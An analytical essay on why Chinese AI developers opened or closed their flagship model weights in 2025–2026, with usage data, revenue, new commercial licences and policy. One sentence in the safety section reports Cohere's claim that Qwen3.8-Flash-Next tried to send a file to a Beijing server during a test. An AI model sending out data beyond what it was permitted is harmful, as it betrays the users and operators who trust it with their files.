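Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, explained at the summit why a small lead can still be worth a lot. In his example, the best model gets eight or nine of an employee's ten daily tasks right, and a cheaper one gets five or six. The employee doesn't know which answers are wrong, so using the cheaper model also means spending time checking them. Yao said this is why many Americans pay $200 a month for the best model when the next best costs $50 or $20. This is a good reply to Fu Sheng's 2024 argument that most businesses don't need the best model. But Fu was thinking of narrow tasks for which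 a company can adapt and test a model beforehand, and he may still be right about those.

Lin was worried about computing power. He said American companies might have ten to a hundred times as much and use a great deal of it for research, while most of Alibaba's went to serving existing customers.

### Releases, downloads and use

By number of releases, open source won in China. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025. The count is a poor measure of quality, though, since a small variant counts as much as a flagship.

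Chinese companies also lead in downloads. Their models accounted for 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, just ahead of American developers' 15.8%. In September 2025 Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models, and 63% of new models adapted from existing ones had a Chinese base. These figures show that China overtook the United States in open models, but they don't measure whether open models overtook closed ones, because closed models can't be downloaded.

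The best data on that question come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers can send requests to hundreds of open and closed models. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. For each week they added up the tokens that users sent and received, and calculated

share of Chinese open models = tokens handled by Chinese open models / all tokens on OpenRouter

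The share rose from a low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. It averaged 13.0% over the year, against 13.7% for open models from elsewhere and about 70% for closed models from outside China. The 30% that people often quote is therefore a peak, but it still reflects real growth, because Aubakirova and colleagues found that use of open models stayed up after the first weeks of a release.

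OpenRouter's data leave out most of the people Chinese companies serve. About 83% of the tokens were in English and under 5% in simplified Chinese. The data also exclude anyone who uses a chatbot app, buys directly from a developer or runs a model privately. People who run models privately use only open ones, while the other two groups include most customers of OpenAI and ByteDance, so it is hard to say whether the omissions favour open or closed models. Employees of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote the study.

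Token counts also don't measure spending. About a third of the traffic to Chinese open models was role-play, such as interactive stories, and 39% was programming and technology. In programming, Anthropic's closed Claude models accounted for more than 60% of spending for most of the period. Caixin calls DeepSeek the world's most-used model provider by tokens over the same year. That claim probably comes from a ranking in the OpenRouter study, which puts DeepSeek first with 14.37 trillion tokens but covers only open models.

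### Users and revenue

Closed models were ahead among Chinese consumers by the end of 2025. DeepSeek's app had overtaken Doubao in February, but by December Doubao was again the largest AI app in China, with 172 million monthly users. Alibaba's Qwen app had passed 30 million. Neither Doubao's success nor the DeepSeek app's is a strong argument for its maker's choice between closed and open models.

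Open source did worst on revenue. Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 191 million, or about 12 yuan for every yuan it earned. MiniMax lost roughly 3.6 billion yuan in nine months. Closed developers lose money too, and OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, so openness isn't necessarily to blame. But neither start-up had shown that publishing weights would pay for the next model, and Robin Li's main objection in 2024 was that it wouldn't.

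ByteDance led the Chinese market for selling access to models, with a 37.5% share in the first half of 2025. This only modestly supports the case for closed models, because cloud companies in that market sell access to open models too. Although the market had grown more than fivefold in a year, it was worth only 1.29 billion yuan, about $184 million, for the half-year. A Chinese company that published its best model in 2025 was therefore giving up little revenue, while an American company would have put billions of dollars at risk.

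## Why some companies closed their best models in 2026 while others kept them open

Alibaba and Zhipu were among the most open Chinese companies in 2025, but in the spring of 2026 both kept some new models closed. Around the start of April, Alibaba launched three models that customers could use only through its cloud platform and chatbot site. They included Qwen3.6-Plus, which is mainly for coding, and Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles text, images, sound and video. Zhipu also offered GLM-5-Turbo only as a hosted service.

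Hwang, a reporter for the South Korean site DigitalToday, cited the companies' reasons from the South China Morning Post. Alibaba Cloud said that developers downloaded its Omni models less than its others. That explains why it gained little from opening them, but not why it closed Qwen3.6-Plus. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, was more direct, telling investors that customers who had planned to run open models on their own servers were moving to cloud APIs, and that Zhipu no longer needed open source to become known abroad. His second reason is close to Yang Zhilin's 2024 prediction that companies publish models while they need attention.

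The change in April was smaller than it looked, because Alibaba had already kept its top model, Qwen3-Max, closed in September 2025. Closing Omni was a change, since Alibaba had published the previous version. Alibaba also continued to open smaller models. Qwen's GitHub project page lists a 22 April release of the weights for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model.

### The argument that Chinese companies couldn't afford openness

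ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* argued that month that Chinese companies would keep closing their best models because they were short of money. Investors from the Gulf had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. The Japanese investor Masayoshi Son had put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese developers. The Chinese state had spent heavily on chips but had barely begun to support the companies that train models. ChinaTalk wrote that small open models could still help a company find customers abroad but wouldn't pay for the huge computing clusters that the next models needed. It expected future open releases to come mostly from companies whose models were slightly behind the best Chinese ones.

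The funding gap was real, but closing a company's best model would not necessarily fill it. The Chinese market for model access was still small in 2025, so a company that closed its best model would have needed rapid growth to pay for the next one. A company short of money is usually also short of chips, which limits how many customers it can serve with a closed model.

Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg Opinion was more cautious in a column that the Taipei Times ran in April. She expected companies to mix open and closed releases, and expected Zhipu and MiniMax, which had recently gone public, to face pressure from shareholders. She wrote that closing the best models was one way out of China's price war. She considered DeepSeek's next release the real test of whether the open tradition would last.

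### Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro

Moonshot announced its best model, Kimi K3, in mid-July and published the weights on 27 July, as it had promised. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* summarizes Moonshot's own tests, in which K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Claude Fable 5.

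Alibaba followed with Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August. Its project page dates the release of the weights to 12 August, but *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (Lv, 2026), a report for Yicai, gives 13 August, the same day as the official version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek also published V4 Pro's weights. V4 Pro scored 62.7 on DeepSWE, a test of coding agents, up from 12.8 for its preview version.

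Three companies had opened their flagships within four months of ChinaTalk's article, so its prediction that open models would lag behind China's best models was wrong. Zhipu, one of the two companies whose closures had prompted the article, had also published GLM-5.2. But the article's premise that these companies needed revenue was better supported, because Moonshot and Alibaba both attached new commercial conditions to their weights.

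Qwen3.8-Max was the first of Alibaba's Max models with public weights, as Lv says. Qwen's page for the weights, released in August, also calls them the first open release of a Max-class model. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Qwen3-Max as closed, and its later article *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that Alibaba's top models had been closed since late 2025. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, an article for The Next Web, contrasts the closed Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships". That contrast fits Qwen3.8-Max and the Qwen3 flagship of April 2025, but not the closed Max models released between them.

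The August weights also lacked some of the full product's features. The downloadable model accepts only text and always reasons before it answers. The version on Alibaba's cloud also accepts images, can skip the reasoning, and comes with built-in tools. So customers who wanted all of Qwen3.8-Max's features still had to buy it from Alibaba.

In a leaked 2026 talk to current or potential investors, Liang Wenfeng reportedly spoke of releasing the same model that DeepSeek uses itself. If the leak is accurate, he was still keeping his 2024 promise not to close DeepSeek's models and was making the case for openness to investors, whereas in 2024 he had no plans to raise money. But a leaked remark is weaker evidence than a public commitment, and it doesn't bind DeepSeek.

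### What the new licences charge for

Under the 2025 licence for Moonshot's K2, only the largest businesses had to display the model's name. K3's licence keeps that rule and adds a more important one, as the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out on the day Moonshot published the weights. According to the licence text on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, the new rule covers any company that sells access to language models and lets customers control the inputs. Such a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million in any 12 months.

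The threshold counts all of the group's revenue, not just revenue from K3, so a large cloud company needs an agreement even if it has only one customer for the model. The newsletter Interconnected called the threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Companies are exempt if they use K3 internally or access it through Moonshot or one of its certified partners.

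Alibaba adopted a similar rule. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, the revenue threshold for Qwen3.8-Max is $50 million in 12 months, and the rule covers sellers of an "AI work assistant" as well as sellers of model access. The licence for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, defines such an assistant as a product mainly for coding or office work and lists Alibaba's Qoder and QwenWork as examples. The clause seems designed to stop competitors from using Alibaba's weights to build rivals to those products without paying. The rule is stricter for Flash-Next, even though it is the smaller model, because these sellers need a separate licence whatever their revenue.

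MiniMax went further with its M2.7 model, whose licence allows free use only for non-commercial purposes and requires written permission for anything else. Users objected, and the news aggregator PulseAugur lists a post in which a MiniMax employee acknowledged the complaints while announcing the terms of the next model, M3.

| Model | Who needs the developer's permission for commercial use |
|---|---|
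| Kimi K3 | Sellers of model access with group revenue above $20 million in 12 months |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Sellers of model access or AI work assistants with revenue above $50 million in 12 months |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Sellers of model access or AI work assistants of any size |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Nobody (Apache 2.0) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Every commercial user |

These licences address the main commercial weakness of open weights in 2025, which was that rivals could sell a company's model without paying the company. BestHub, a site for software developers, blamed the stricter terms on the cloud businesses of ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu, which had begun to sell cheap coding subscriptions that ran on other companies' open models. By August, Alibaba was itself one of the companies trying to solve this problem.

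It is unclear how much the licences will earn. Moonshot could take up to 30% of a reseller's sales, according to a Reuters report cited by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *开源AI“免费午餐”结束?阿里千问拟向大客户收费* ("Is open-source AI's 'free lunch' over? Alibaba's Qwen plans to charge large customers"). Alibaba hadn't settled its own share when the article appeared on 7 August. Neither company's revenue from these agreements is public. Alibaba's shares rose 7% in Hong Kong after the change, according to Forkast, but investors may have been responding to the model rather than the licence.

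### Using other companies' chips

Moonshot also had a practical reason to publish K3's weights. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. American export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to advanced chips since 2022, so it couldn't easily buy more capacity. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets a company draw on "extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". He expected large platforms such as Databricks, an American data company, to offer K3.

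The new licence makes this more attractive to Moonshot. Suppose a cloud company sells $10 million of access to K3 and pays Moonshot the highest reported share. Moonshot receives $3 million without running any of the computers. If it served those customers itself, it would keep the full $10 million minus the cost of serving them, but in late July it didn't have the capacity. It therefore couldn't have made most of the sales it lost to other companies. If Moonshot had plenty of chips, it might lose more money on each customer who went to a reseller than it received from the reseller.

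Whether a company has a large cloud business may explain the split better than funding does. Moonshot has no such business and is short of computing power, so it gains when others run its models. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance all have clouds, and each kept at least some of its leading models closed in 2026. ChinaTalk noted in April that Tencent delivered its flagship Hunyuan models only through its cloud, while Baidu's Ernie 5.0 was still closed. Zhipu fits this pattern less well, since it closed GLM-5-Turbo despite having no comparable cloud.

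Alibaba's decision to open Qwen3.8-Max doesn't fit either, unless competition forced it. Some evidence suggests it did. TMTPost (钛媒体), in *千问迎战Kimi、DeepSeek,阿里的胜算在哪?* ("Qwen takes on Kimi and DeepSeek: what are Alibaba's chances?"), wrote that Alibaba had spent two weeks promoting the model before its launch on 3 August, so the promotion began within days of K3's debut. Alibaba must have started training the model long before that, but it could have decided late to publish the weights. With K3 about to become available to everyone, Alibaba would have risked losing the developers who had made Qwen the most downloaded family of open models if it had kept Qwen3.8-Max closed.

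Openness also brings talent and attention, as Liang argued in 2024. Webster (2026) adds in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that start-ups had seen how much attention DeepSeek received and hoped for the same when they looked for investors and staff. Zhang Peng's remark in April suggests that this benefit shrinks once developers know a company's name.

### November: one company opens, another closes

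Moonshot published the weights of its next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). In the announcement, Kimi's team called it Moonshot's most capable open-weight model in its size class. On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a hosted service but kept its weights private, promising to publish only the smaller Qwen4 models.

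Yang's 2024 rule, that leaders close their models and followers open them, doesn't explain this pair of decisions. Stan reports from Alibaba's charts that Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, counts Qwen4-Max first on only four of the 16 tests that Alibaba published. Alibaba said Qwen4-Max beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on some coding tests, so neither company's model was clearly better overall. But on at least one important test, the model Alibaba closed was behind the one Moonshot published.

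Alibaba also did not use the closed weights to raise its price. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than Qwen3.8-Max. It also uses a quarter fewer parameters for each token (71 billion instead of 95 billion), so Alibaba may have passed on lower running costs without reducing its margin. Still, Thorbecke had suggested in April that closing models could help companies escape the price war, and it did not do so for Alibaba in this case. Alibaba probably had little room to charge more because Kimi was available from several suppliers.

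Alibaba did gain control over who sells the model. Under the August licence, it had to negotiate with large resellers, and smaller ones owed it nothing. With Qwen4-Max, it keeps every sale. Alibaba may have concluded that the licence earned too little, though three months was a short trial. Or it may have returned to its usual practice, since every Max model from September 2025 until August 2026 had been closed. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions, and it would make the August release an exception.

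Safety is a less convincing explanation for keeping Qwen4-Max closed. Stan reports that Alibaba removed training data that could have made the model better at cyberattacks. In October, the Canadian AI company Cohere had said that the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test. Hosting a model lets Alibaba block dangerous requests and correct faults quickly. But removing the attack data would have made the weights easier to publish if safety were the main concern, and Alibaba still plans to open the smaller models.

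### What the government has encouraged

On 17 July 2026, around the time Moonshot announced K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "We must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Some observers read this as official backing for open weights, but Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, thinks they read too much into one line. Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better safeguards against losing control of it. The phrase "open source and openness" also dates back to China's 2017 national AI plan, written before large language models existed, where it referred to sharing technology in general.

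The five-year plan that China approved in March 2026 calls for a stronger open-source system, but ChinaTalk notes that the plan doesn't connect this to AI. Official writers have also used "open source" as a metaphor for China's way of helping other countries develop. This is evidence that officials like the idea, and a company that publishes its weights can expect some political credit, but it doesn't show that officials tell companies what to publish. Alibaba and Zhipu closed models within weeks of the plan's approval, and Moonshot had promised to release K3's weights before Xi's speech could have influenced that decision.

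People have speculated since R1 that Beijing would eventually order companies to close their models. Webster agrees that it could, but infers from the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 that officials didn't see those models as an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because the state already monitors China's internet closely and the largest models need very expensive hardware. He thinks a threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change them. Alibaba's move to a closed model in November doesn't support the speculation, because Moonshot had published a comparable model less than two weeks earlier, which would be hard to explain if a general order were in force. Beijing could have privately instructed Alibaba alone, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

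### Verdicts in the Chinese press

In April the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper that Alibaba owns, presented the closures as a turn towards making money. By August, coverage on the mainland was much more favourable to openness. Zhang (2026) quoted the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*, a report for the state-run Global Times. Ma said that closed models are essentially products while open ones create ecosystems, and thought the shortage of chips had pushed Chinese companies towards efficient models that others could run. Lv, writing ten days later, expected open models to push down the prices and profits of closed ones.

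Lv's best evidence was price. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a seventh as much as Grok 4.6, a closed American model released the same day with broadly similar results. Lv also cited Hugging Face figures giving Chinese models 41% of downloads, but those figures again compare open models only with each other. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) recalled in the introduction to its podcast episode *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026) that many people in the industry had expected advanced AI to belong almost entirely to closed models.

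Phoenix was the most sceptical in August, when it asked whether the free lunch was ending. Its article was about fees for large users, though, and developers could still download the weights without paying. TMTPost asked whether Qwen's reputation was keeping up with its test scores.

Chinese reports on Qwen4-Max in November paid little attention to the weights. 新智元's *阿里新一代大模型曝光,全球开发者抢测Qwen4* (2026) ("Alibaba's new model revealed as developers worldwide rush to test Qwen4") praised the games and animations that the preview version produced. 杨翔菲's (Yang Xiangfei) Shanghai Securities News story, *阿里Qwen4正式发布 单任务平均费用大降6成* (2026) ("Alibaba officially releases Qwen4, average cost per task falls 60%"), led with rankings and costs. Phoenix's *阿里发布Qwen4-Max* (2026) and TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* both reported that Alibaba would open the small and medium-sized models, but neither mentioned that it was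 keeping the largest one closed, which The Next Web put in its headline. The Chinese reports were short launch-day stories that stayed close to Alibaba's announcement, so the omission may be weak evidence of what Chinese developers thought.
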